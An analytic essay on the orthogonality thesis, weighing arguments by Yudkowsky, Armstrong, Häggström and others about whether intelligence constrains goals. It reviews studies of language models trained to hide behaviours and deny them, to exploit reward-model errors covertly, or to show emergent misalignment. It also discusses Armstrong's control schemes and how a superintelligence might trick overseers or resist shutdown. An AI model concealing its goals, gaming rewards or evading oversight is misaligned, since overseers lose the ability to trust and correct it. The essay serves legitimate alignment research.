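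Yudkowsky calls the assumption that would make such an argument work "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate anyone who understands it. Philosophers usually use "moral internalism" for a weaker view, that when I call something right, part of what I claim is that it motivates me. The weaker view doesn't threaten the thesis, because a paperclip maximizer need never sincerely call anything right.

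The formula with a world model is a good test for the universalist view because it doesn't evaluate whether paperclips are worth making. Moral arguments enter its calculations only as facts about what people will say and do when they hear them. Since the formula computes which policy produces the most paperclips, it could predict all of moral philosophy correctly and still output that policy.

A universalist could say that this agent isn't really intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres (enormous structures that capture a star's energy), or that it doesn't truly understand morality, even if it can predict everything people will say about right and wrong. Both replies accept that the agent can exist and dispute only how to describe it. A universalist could instead say that indifference to morality must make the agent worse at getting paperclips. This would deny that the agent can exist,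 but it can't be true of the unbounded formula, which by construction picks the policy with the most expected paperclips. It might be true of agents with limited resources, which the stronger readings address.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, don't need to deny that such an agent can exist. They object that the argument for existential risk switches between general and instrumental intelligence. As Häggström quotes them, they ask whether a defender thinks a superintelligent machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would be able to but not do so, would reflect on them but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision.

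Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking we can. He also argues that it would not fail to act on its goals, since a machine's goals just are what it acts towards. He expects the machine to reflect on its goals to some extent, although how much is an open question. He expects it to revise them rarely, because it would judge any new goal by its current one.

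Müller and Cannon's best example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Defenders of the risk argument readily imagine it thinking that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They never seem to imagine it thinking that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to credit the machine with the first two thoughts but not the last two.

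Häggström answers by separating two senses in which a thought can be accessible. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. All of the thoughts at issue are weakly accessible. But intelligence makes false conclusions less accessible in the strong sense, and no one would fault a superintelligent machine for failing to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure minus suffering, the machine can recognize that the claim is true without caring.

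This seems to me only partly right, since Müller and Cannon could mean "negative utility" in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

Häggström takes this possibility seriously. He says it can save us only if three things are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part, and the combination can't be more probable than its least probable part.

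The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't adopt a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until I find something worthier". He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes, contrary to the Tall Order, that a stable paperclip goal is possible. The formula removes the circularity for the existence reading, since it specifies an agent with a fixed goal without assuming anything about morality. If that agent counts as intelligent and as knowing the moral truths, the third part of the Tall Order is false. Defenders of the Tall Order would have to define intelligence or knowledge more demandingly, or restrict the Tall Order to agents with limited resources.

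Bostrom argued that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate an agent without desires. Even if some beliefs can, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. And even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

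Some moral realists compare ethics with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus, and it would know that there are no married bachelors. It would know these things through general reasoning rather than observation, and these realists see no reason why it couldn't learn that suffering is bad in the same way. They argue that it would then act on that knowledge, because doing otherwise would be irrational in the way that Parfit thought it irrational to ignore pain on future Tuesdays.

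The comparison between calculus and morality is weak at a crucial point, because a machine that gets its calculus wrong will make fewer paperclips, but one that ignores its knowledge that suffering is bad need not. False moral views can also be consistent, so a machine that removes every contradiction from its beliefs might still hold them. Parfit's man makes no factual mistake, since he knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt and plans competently around a strange preference. The argument is supposed to prove that a highly intelligent machine would also be rational in Parfit's richer sense, so it cannot assume this.

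A realist can also grant that an intelligent paperclip maximizer is conceivable and ask whether a machine that people train to be far more intelligent than themselves would keep such a goal. That is a reasonable question, but a realist who asks it has accepted the existence reading and is now disputing what people could build or what is likely.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the distinction in different terms. It defines intelligence as the ability to optimize for a given goal, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal is worth optimizing. If intelligence implied wisdom, the thesis would be false. The paper also considers the objection that a truly intelligent agent would take account of the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because these matter to almost any goal. But that gives the agent only instrumental reasons to be careful, so it would stop being careful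 when care no longer served its goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". It concludes that scenarios like the paperclip catastrophe are highly unrealistic. The premise is plausible for animals, but it describes how one kind of intelligence came about, and the existence reading allows agents with any history or none. The objection would count against the thesis only if it applied to the machines that people can actually make.

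## The buildability reading: agents with limited resources that people could make

The ideal agents that support the existence reading need more computing power than the world around them contains. To apply the thesis to real machines, a defender has to show that much smaller agents can have the same range of goals, and then that people could make them. Armstrong starts with ideal agents such as AIXI, then considers agents that could exist in our universe whether or not anyone could build them, and finally human-level and superhuman AIs that people could build.

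In the template, each step down shrinks the class A. For agents that people could build, the claim also becomes conditional, because it doesn't assume that people can reach every level. A rendering of the buildability reading is, for each level n,

(∃π ∈ B: π reaches level n) → (∀U ∈ G, ∃π ∈ B: π has goal U and π reaches level n),

where B contains the agents that people could build and the arrow means "if … then". If people can't build any agent at level n, the claim is true of that level but empty.

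"Could build" can mean that people might end up with an agent, even by accident, or that they could reliably make it on purpose. In the second sense, B is smaller because it excludes machines whose goals people could produce only by accident, so the claim is stronger. A warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals needs only the first sense, but Yudkowsky's claim that people could build a nice AI needs something like the second, at least for nice goals.

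### Armstrong's two theses

Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", except overcomplicated or self-referring ones. He argues directly that this holds for ideal agents. For agents that people could build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, so he settles for the weaker thesis that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

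Like Bostrom's sentence, the weaker thesis could mean either that intelligence makes few goals impossible or that it makes few goals unlikely. The words "could have" fit the first meaning better. Armstrong also says that designers will probably aim at a narrow target among the possible goals, and that the thesis is mainly a warning to them, which fits the first meaning too. But he concludes that we can't rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent, which is easy to read as a claim about probability. A claim about possibility supports that conclusion only if "rely on" means "be certain of".

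In a 2012 draft, Armstrong separated the two by adding a "Bayesian" version of the thesis. According to this version, people could give AIs more or less any goal, as far as anyone knows before they start building them. He expected this version to narrow as research progressed, and to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because by then we would know which goals were likely. The published paper omits it. The draft's reasoning implies that evidence from trained systems, once it exists, should count for more than thought experiments about what someone might build.

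### An unlimited designer with a limited product

To argue that the thesis holds for agents that could exist in our world, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with goal G and practically unlimited resources. Its task is to design the AI that would be most effective at achieving G in our universe. That AI would be the intelligent real-world agent that the thesis requires. The designer can't exist, but Armstrong says this doesn't matter because the AI it designs could.

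He is right that a program that fits in our world is a possible program, however anyone came to describe it. But this doesn't show whether people could find it. For example, an unlimited designer could write the prime factors of some enormous number on a slip of paper, and that slip could exist in our world even if no human ever worked out the factors.

The argument has a larger gap before that point. In symbols of our own, since Armstrong uses none, the designer picks

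π_G = argmax V(π, G), with π ranging over W,

where W is the class of agents that fit in our world and V(π, G) measures how well π achieves G. As with the earlier argument that some program always scores highest, the best member of the class may still be a poor one. If G is Yudkowsky's quantum-fingerprint goal, the best limited agent does no better than one that ignores the goal. The designer has still done its job perfectly, because nothing in W was better. So the argument leaves open whether the best available agent for G is highly capable.

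This problem can be partly repaired because Armstrong counts committees and corporations as algorithms if they act enough like agents. If a company of engineers would make a million paperclips for pay, then the company is in W, so the best agent for paperclips makes at least a million. More generally, for every goal that hired people could pursue well, the best limited agent does at least as well as they would. This gives a lower bound, but only for goals that people can make progress on.

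The repaired argument also doesn't show that the winner wants G, since the designer chooses by results. Suppose that powerful rivals can read an agent's goals and destroy any agent that values paperclips for their own sake. The designer would then send out an agent that wants something harmless and makes paperclips along the way. Miller and colleagues say their counterexamples depend on the environment, so they count only against a thesis that has to hold in every environment. Armstrong's real-world claim falls between their strong and weak theses because it concerns only our environment. A case with goal-reading rivals refutes it only if our world contains such rivals.

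Armstrong then asks what someone who denies real-world existence has to believe. There must be a goal G such that:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
2. A being with goal G and arbitrarily great intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
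4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so.
5. The same would be true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce a highly efficient agent that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

He finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong. But he also says that the later ones follow from the first, so someone who denies the thesis makes one large commitment rather than seven separate ones. The list is more useful as a set of ways to refute the denier, because disproving any later claim would disprove the first.

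Armstrong thinks the fourth claim contradicts everything we know about human nature. But we know from human nature only that a society might try very hard to do almost anything, not that it would succeed. The fourth claim is true and unsurprising for the quantum fingerprint, and obviously false for paperclips. The society's motive is also a problem. A footnote allows it to be a threat, where a powerful being promises the society great rewards for designing an algorithm with goal G and destruction for failing. That is enough for the third claim, where the society only has to design something. In the fourth, the society itself is supposed to be the algorithm with goal G, but a society acting under a threat has survival as its final goal. Someone who denies the thesis can therefore grant that people would make paperclips under threat and still deny that any efficient agent could want paperclips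 for their own sake.

### Human-level machines

Armstrong begins his case for AIs that people could build with designs whose utility function can be replaced. In these designs, the utility function is part of the program and the machine consults it when choosing, so replacing it changes what the machine does. He distinguishes this from a utility function that an observer has written to summarise a machine's choices, where changing the summary doesn't affect the machine. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for designs with a replaceable utility function. It is close to trivial once someone can write the new goal in terms that the machine can evaluate, a difficulty that he mentions in a footnote and sets aside. He gives other arguments for agents without a replaceable utility function.

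One of these is that human goals vary enormously. His examples include saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and conceptual artists. He argues that if any human has ever had a goal, and people can build AIs, then they could build a human-level AI with a similar goal. This is most convincing for a digital copy of that person's brain. For other designs, it relies on the assumption that people will model their AIs on human minds and will find human goals the easiest to implement. He calls this assumption reasonable, and it may be, but people might be able to build a human-level AI without being able to copy a brain.

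The range of human goals is also narrower than the examples suggest, because people have many desires at once. The accountant who loves ledgers also gets hungry and lonely, and a mind copied from a person would keep those other desires. Nobody has ever cared only about paperclips. Armstrong therefore proposes ways to go beyond human goals: rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, running whole societies of AIs under different evolutionary pressures, or taking a copy of a devoted charity worker and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits that the last is more speculative.

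Armstrong also suggests turning instrumental goals into final ones, because people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. One part of the AI, the gunman, would measure progress towards G and punish or erase the rest when progress was poor. The gunman would need only enough intelligence to tell whether things were going well. This would extend the range of goals to anything easily measurable, but the threatened part still wants to survive, so it would work just as hard to fool the measurement if that were easier. Armstrong replies that a humanlike subagent would come to adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes adopt their captors' aims. This is a guess about psychology, and he doesn't claim that it holds for other designs.

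Other methods include adding random errors to a program and then using evolution to restore its intelligence, combining two agents into one that pursues a compromise, and building an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate a given agent. Armstrong concludes that people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that a human can comprehend. His conclusion doesn't cover goals that a more capable machine could hold but that are too intricate for any human to understand.

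### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, which he defines as AI that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks. People would create such an AI through some process, such as directed evolution or self-improvement, and that process might never produce an AI with certain goals. He names two ways the thesis could be false. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Convergence is the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of current human motivations.

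The 2012 draft defined incompleteness as the claim that there are "some goals" that no such superintelligence could have. This didn't clearly contradict the orthogonality thesis, because a thesis about "more or less any" goal allows a few exceptions. The published wording fixes this by requiring large categories of goals.

If there were a thousand equally important categories of goals, and people could build superintelligences with goals from only 600 of them, convergence would be false by a wide margin. The orthogonality thesis would also be false, because ruling out 400 categories is not "extremely little constraint". Refuting convergence therefore doesn't establish orthogonality, and this is the main weakness in Armstrong's discussion of superintelligence. He says that incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but he argues mostly against convergence because that is what people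 often debate.

His case against convergence begins with its wording. The claim that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all very efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how strong a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a good objection to the view that efficiency alone produces kindness, but most defenders of convergence have in mind a broader kind of intelligence than skill at chess.

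The main argument is that convergence requires three things to be true of the vast majority of goals: a superintelligence with the goal can exist, someone with the goal can build a superintelligence, and every attempt to give it that goal still fails. The attempts must fail even when the builder expects the AI's goals to drift and does everything possible to prevent it. A builder with immoral goals, for instance, would program the AI not to care about morality. An agent that tried to raise its own intelligence would also have to fail to keep its goal. Armstrong adds that even if builders do fail, their failures might scatter the resulting goals more widely instead of making them converge.

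This is a good argument against convergence, which is true only if nearly all builders would fail for nearly all goals. But incompleteness could be true even if they failed only for certain kinds of goals, and a builder's determination is little evidence that there are no such goals. Armstrong concedes that his argument works against incompleteness only "in a weaker fashion", because it is more plausible that some types of goals would be out of reach.

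### Joining a question-answerer to an agent

Armstrong's oracle argument is stronger against incompleteness. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including the consequences of a decision. If a human-level AI with goal G is attached to an oracle, it can ask what each possible action would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G. The combined system is then a superintelligence with goal G.

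If people can build oracles, a superhuman system can have any goal that a human-level AI can have. This rules out incompleteness for all of those goals at once, which the argument about determined builders didn't do.

How well the system works depends on what the human-level AI asks the oracle. If the AI has to propose every plan and the oracle only predicts results, there are soon too many plans to check. Twenty decisions with ten options each make 10^20 plans, and asking about them all at a million questions a second would take about three million years. The AI would have to choose a few to ask about, and it might never think of the best ones. It could instead ask the oracle which plan would lead to the most paperclips. The oracle would then do the searching, and the combined system would plan as well as the oracle can.

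Opponents will reply that nobody can build such an oracle, because a system able to answer these questions would have its own goals and slant its answers. Armstrong responds that every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them, so it would be odd if people could make this ability available only to AIs with certain goals. His argument is convincing about the ability itself, but less convincing about whether people could get honest access to it in a finished machine, especially one trained as a whole.

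Armstrong also proposes ways to control a superintelligence that doesn't want G. A large committee of human-level AIs devoted to G could check everything it does. He grants that this fails if the superintelligence is far enough beyond them to trick or seduce any such committee. People could also promise a moral AI a large enough reward for serving G for one day, switch it off before giving the reward, and do the same with a new copy the next morning. Or they could give the AI goals in a fictional world that they control, and trade favours there for advice about the real world. These schemes would get G done, but they don't produce an agent that wants G, unless the committee counts as part of the agent.

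From this, Armstrong compiles a second list of seven things that denying the orthogonality thesis requires. To see how many of these incompleteness needs, suppose the only closed goals are too intricate for any human-level mind to hold, although a superintelligence could hold them easily.

| What Armstrong says denial requires | Does this form of incompleteness need it? |
|---|---|
| Some entity with goal G can build a superintelligence, but not one with goal G | No: no human-level builder can have G |
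| G can't arise by accident, and errors don't much widen the range of goals | Yes for G itself, but errors could widen the range elsewhere |
| People can't build oracles or general-purpose planners | No: these could serve every simpler goal |
| A superintelligence can always trick its overseers | No: no human-level overseer wants G |
| People can create an algorithm that does certain things if it will stay on afterwards, but not one that does the same if it will be switched off | No |
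| An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake | No |
| No trick can constrain a superintelligence's goals | No: tricks could work for every simpler goal |

Whether the remaining part of the last requirement holds depends on what "could build" means. If a superintelligence has a slot for its goal, its makers could fill the slot with a trillion random bits and get a goal that none of them understands. So they could build an agent with any goal of that length, if building it by chance counts. They couldn't build an agent with an intricate goal on purpose, because they couldn't hold the goal in mind well enough to choose it.

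A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft raises a different problem. An agent may need some "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and the same ability may reliably lead it to decide that one particular goal is right. This hypothesis would explain many of the seven items, and the commenter doesn't find the others very unlikely. The items can be much more likely to all be true if they share an explanation than if they are independent. Seven independent items with a probability of one half each would all be true less than 1% of the time, but if a hypothesis with a probability of 10% made all seven true, their joint probability would be at least 10%. Armstrong replied that he meant to show that convergence was very unlikely, not impossible. The commenter thought it was more likely than that, and neither of them had evidence that would settle the question.

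### Setting a language model's goals by training

Language models are neural networks with no separate component where a goal can be specified, so they belong to the harder case Armstrong took on. They can also be used to test the objection that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises against separating intelligence from values. If that objection applies to trained machines, trainers should find it hard to change a model's values without also changing its abilities.

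*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test, with a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours. The researchers trained small sets of additional weights to give an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one of 14 behaviours. One is a strong concern for animals that leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Others include flattery and becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

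The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which "PRISM-4", an invented AI, had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Combining 14 behaviours with two methods at each stage produced 56 models. They put each model through 50 scenarios, and another language model scored how clearly its responses showed the behaviour. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

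Sheshadri and colleagues also tested three of the models on four instruction-following benchmarks, where they kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. This is some evidence that trainers can change a model's dispositions with little loss of ability, but it covers only three of the 56 models and one kind of ability. The three models also sometimes invented facts, wandered off topic or produced inappropriate content.

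The training methods also gave many of the models two dispositions together, a behaviour and a tendency to conceal it. An investigating AI that could only chat with the models, and then had ten guesses, identified the hidden behaviour in just 35.5% of its attempts. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58%.

Many of these behaviours are habits, not final goals. A model that becomes peppier as a conversation continues, for example, is not steering the world towards any outcome. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model that comes closer to having a final goal. It exploits systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and conceals that this is its objective. This one objective can explain many different actions, as a final goal should. But that doesn't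 show whether the model would keep exploiting the errors if doing so brought it nothing else. Exploiting them may be a means to something else, as making paperclips is for the contractor who does it for pay.

A second group of experiments suggests that trainers can't always change one value without changing others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code and found that it gave malicious responses to unrelated prompts. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training "emergent misalignment". Wang and colleagues also found it under other conditions, including when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), says that an internal feature representing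 a "misaligned persona" controls the effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach models a narrow task without making them misaligned more broadly. They trained several models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, and tested them on up to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm, with 50 or 100 responses to each. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow task, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. For one model trained on the financial data, they also varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a schedule that would teach the task just as well but lead to better behavior in general. They found none, and the differences between schedules shrank as they collected more responses.

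Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad training data is only part of the explanation. When they trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training. After narrow training, a model's behaviour on individual questions also correlated weakly with that of the original model before any safety training, at about 0.3 on average on the two larger sets of questions. Training seems to alter dispositions the model already has, so the result depends partly on the original model.

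Ability may suffer too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on insecure code damaged models' handling of personas much more than training on matched secure code did. The models trained on insecure code also responded differently from ordinary models playing toxic characters, which is reason to doubt that they had simply adopted a coherent set of bad values.

The broad effect can make a model worse as well as better, and researchers can partly undo it, so these results don't show convergence. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that misaligned models also show less activity in certain other internal features, and that reactivating some of these can realign a model. If the results threaten the buildability reading, it is because training may be unable to produce some goals. A utility function specifies everything an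 agent cares about, so an agent that likes to give reckless financial advice but is otherwise kind has a different U from one that is reckless about everything. If training always turned the first agent into the second, that method could not produce the first agent's goal, even though both agents would be equally easy to describe.

The evidence doesn't show that it always does. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found the general form of misalignment much easier to reach than the narrow one, but better methods might reduce that difference. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models for behaviours they hadn't planted. The only one they could reproduce was that some models invented the user's next message and answered as the user. A mistake in one set of training data caused this. After they corrected it and retrained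 the models, the rate in the worst-affected model dropped from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. They had therefore given the models a range of odd dispositions without causing any broad shift that the scan could detect. The ordinary conversations mixed into some of the training data may have helped, or flattery and pep may be less closely tied to other values than sabotage is. No one has yet run the comparison that would separate these explanations.

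All of these experiments used goals that people could describe, and the demonstration conversations in AuditBench came from a language model that could already act out each behaviour when asked. The experiments therefore support Armstrong's conclusion about goals that humans can comprehend much more than they support the claim about almost any goal. They also changed existing models with a small amount of additional training. They didn't test whether people could train a model from scratch with making paperclips as its only goal and make it as capable as the best models trained for other purposes.

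## The no-extra-cost reading: wanting a goal is no harder than achieving it

A paperclip maximizer could be possible but need twice the computing power of a machine that makes paperclips for money, or need a blind spot that keeps it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano asks whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be an arbitrarily dumb search with arbitrarily large computing power. If so, an agent might count as reaching every level of intelligence while wasting nearly all of its computing power.

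Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms of the thesis differ on whether they allow such waste. The weak form is that some possible agent optimizes for making paperclips, since that goal is tractable. The strong form is that this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal". The only hard part of being a paperclip maximizer would then be working out how to make a lot of paperclips.

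### The strong form as an inequality

Yudkowsky restates the strong form using aliens who pay for results. However well you could work out how to get outcomes with high U if the aliens offered you a fortune for them, an agent that wants those outcomes for themselves can do at least as well. He gives no formula, but a rendering of his words would be

C_want(U, v) ≤ C_paid(U, v), for every U in G and every score v.

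Here C_want(U, v) is the minimum resources an agent needs to expect to score v if U is its final goal. C_paid(U, v) is the minimum it needs to expect the same score if it wants something else and someone pays it for U. Suppose a paid agent needs at least 100 units of computing to make a million paperclips. If an agent that wants paperclips can make them with 100 units or fewer, the strong form holds in this case. If it needs at least 150, the strong form is false but the weak form is still true.

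"Least" refers to the most efficient design of each kind, so even many inefficient paperclip maximizers don't refute the claim if an efficient one is possible. As with the programs that open safes, the score has to be an average over many environments, so that a short program can't score well just by containing a good plan for one environment.

The comparison is fair only if the payment is large. A badly paid agent would make less effort, and the inequality would then be too easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky raises his aliens' offer from a million dollars per paperclip to a galaxy's worth of resources, which would make paperclips anyone's top priority. But an agent could spend its first galaxy on more paperclip factories and then do better only because it was richer. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong form, suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future and perhaps in another universe.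 This is meant to make the belief in payment more like a final goal, but it also stops the agent from using its wages to make more paperclips.

The tractability condition keeps the difficulty of a goal from being attributed to the agent that pursues it. The fingerprint in Yudkowsky's quantum-state example is a SHA-512 hash, a string of 512 bits that changes unpredictably whenever the data changes. If there is no better method than trial and error, making it equal zero would take about 2^512 attempts each time, or roughly 10^154. The aliens' payment wouldn't help us achieve this goal, or the logically impossible goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

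The inequality covers both cases without a special exclusion. No paid agent can succeed with the apples, so C_paid is infinite and the inequality always holds. For the hash, C_paid is astronomically large, if it is finite at all, and an agent that wants the hash to be zero may use just as much. Such an agent would have almost no chance of achieving its goal, but that wouldn't count against the strong form.

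An older wording of the strong form referred to the difficulty of "creating" an intelligent agent to pursue a goal. In November 2023, Yudkowsky changed this to the difficulty in "the existence of" such an agent. The new wording excludes engineering problems. If a team can't find a way to make a neural network care about paperclips, the agent is hard to create, but an efficient paperclip maximizer might still be possible. The strong form as now worded therefore doesn't entail the buildability reading.

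### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky's main argument for the strong form can be set out in five steps:

1. If aliens paid us for paperclips, we could estimate how many paperclips a policy would lead to and search for a policy that leads to many.
2. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anyone asks.
3. An agent could therefore carry out the same search without being offered any payment.
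4. It could act on the result simply because the result is high in paperclips, and this takes no more resources than acting on it for money.
5. So wanting paperclips costs no more than making them for pay.

The first step is the tractability condition, which the goal of making paperclips clearly meets. The second comes from Hume's distinction between statements about what is and what ought to be. Yudkowsky says we can think of a paperclip maximizer as built entirely out of "is" questions. It can function without any judgment about what is worth doing, so it doesn't need a mistaken one.

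Yudkowsky acknowledges that the third step needs more support. An efficient agent has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use computing power on, which requires some ranking of what matters. He answers that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental goals. People working for the aliens would still remember to harvest food and eat it. A paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism because the knowledge would be useful later. A critic who predicts that it will neglect physics for lack of curiosity is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does.

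This reply works if the agent can estimate the value of research as well as the critic can, but making the estimate uses computing power. A scientist who simply enjoys experiments doesn't need to make it. So a curious scientist hired to make paperclips might need fewer resources than a paperclip maximizer that has to estimate the value of every experiment. The maximizer's designer could remove this advantage by building in a rule of thumb, such as "run experiments when there is nothing urgent to do", without making research a final goal. The third step therefore requires that such rules need no more resources than desires do, which is plausible.

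The argument doesn't apply to every oddity a mind might have. An agent that really believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would order the wrong number of crates whether it wanted paperclips, stamps or happy children. Yudkowsky points out that the argument about shared instrumental goals has no counterpart for such a belief.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objects that the argument seems to be about how hard different goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold. We can answer this objection directly for one kind of design. Suppose a planner ranks plans by expected pay and earns a million dollars per paperclip. It calculates the pay by multiplying the expected number of paperclips by a million. If we delete that multiplication, we get an agent that wants paperclips instead of pay. It ranks plans by the expected number of paperclips, which gives the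 same order with slightly less computation.

The paid agent that needs the least computation may not be a planner, however. Years of practice turn a skilled worker's movements into habits, so the worker doesn't calculate wages before each one. A neural network trained on one reward may similarly act well with much less computation per decision than a planner that can accept any goal. The title *Orthogonality is expensive* expresses this kind of worry. But the worry applies to designs with a replaceable goal, which the strong form doesn't require. An agent that wants paperclips could have efficient paperclip-making habits too. To refute the strong form this way, someone would have to show that the same habits take less computation in an agent that makes paperclips for pay than in one that wants them.

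Yudkowsky also argues from the formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, which work for any goal. Anyone who thinks that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life has to claim that researchers can find efficient versions of these formulas for protecting life but not for making paperclips. There is no known reason to expect such a difference, which somewhat weakens the opponents' position but doesn't rule the difference out. Christiano thinks the case for unlimited agents is the only robust argument for orthogonality, but he points out that it doesn't address efficiency.

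### Which difficulties belong to the goal

Yudkowsky uses "the difficulty of a goal" to mean only the difficulty of finding outward actions that achieve it. An agent may also have to work out how to ensure it keeps pursuing U, or what kind of successor would want U. He doesn't count these problems, because counting them would make the strong form true by definition.

Suppose finding a good plan for making paperclips takes 100 units of computing, and a paperclip maximizer needs another 40 to keep itself from losing interest in paperclips. If we count all 140 units as the difficulty of the goal, the agent is exactly as tractable as its goal. This would be true even if the agent needed 40 million extra units instead of 40. If we count only the outward search, the agent needs 40 more units than the goal does, so the strong form is false. Yudkowsky deliberately accepts the risk of being wrong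 because he wants the thesis to be a testable claim about how minds work.

But a paid agent also has to keep wanting something. If every mind needs 40 units to preserve its final goal, the paid agent will use 40 to keep wanting money. Both agents will then need 140 units, and paperclips will have no special disadvantage. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. He says that the strong form would be in trouble if the difficulties arose whenever U was something other than being nice to all sapient life. The comparison therefore depends on whether it is harder to keep wanting paperclips than to keep wanting whatever the paid agent wants.

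His own example of a refutation is an agent that has to be defective to want paperclips. It can keep its goal only if it is unable to think clearly about how pointless the goal is, and this makes it less intelligent. An agent paid to make paperclips could think about their pointlessness and still carry on making them. Whether thinking clearly about a goal's pointlessness would make an agent abandon it is a question about goal preservation, but if it would, the strong form is false as well.

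### Possible sources of an extra cost

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that having a "dumb" goal requires extra compute. As a paperclip maximizer learns more physics, it has to keep translating between its new description of the world and the everyday idea of a bent piece of wire. It has to keep paperclips as its final goal after learning that it got the goal by accident, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive. It also has to defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is logically possible, but argues that it would probably lose to such rivals.

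Not all of these difficulties bear on the strong form. A paid agent needs the same translation, since it has to know what the aliens will accept as a paperclip, and it may face the same rivals. Resisting changes to its own motives could be harder for an agent that wants paperclips, but the essay doesn't estimate how hard it would be. The essay mainly compares paperclip maximizers with agents that pursue power. An agent that cares only about power may well end up with more of it, but the strong form is about which agents can make the most paperclips.

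Christiano suggests more specific mechanisms. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which could start to multiply for their own benefit. An agent with a fixed goal has to work to suppress them, while one that only wants to spread its influence might let its character drift and avoid that work. Some useful algorithms might also optimize only for their sensor readings, and an agent that cares about the outside world might then have to use a constant fraction of its resources to redirect them.

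These would count as extra difficulties if a paid agent could avoid them. An agent that wants only to spread its influence, and believes that paperclips will bring it influence, can let its character drift as long as it keeps that belief. Observation may be enough to keep the belief accurate. An agent that wants paperclips has to protect a desire, which observation doesn't correct in the same way. The strong form implies that protecting the desire is no harder than maintaining the belief, which is much less obvious than the story about the aliens suggests.

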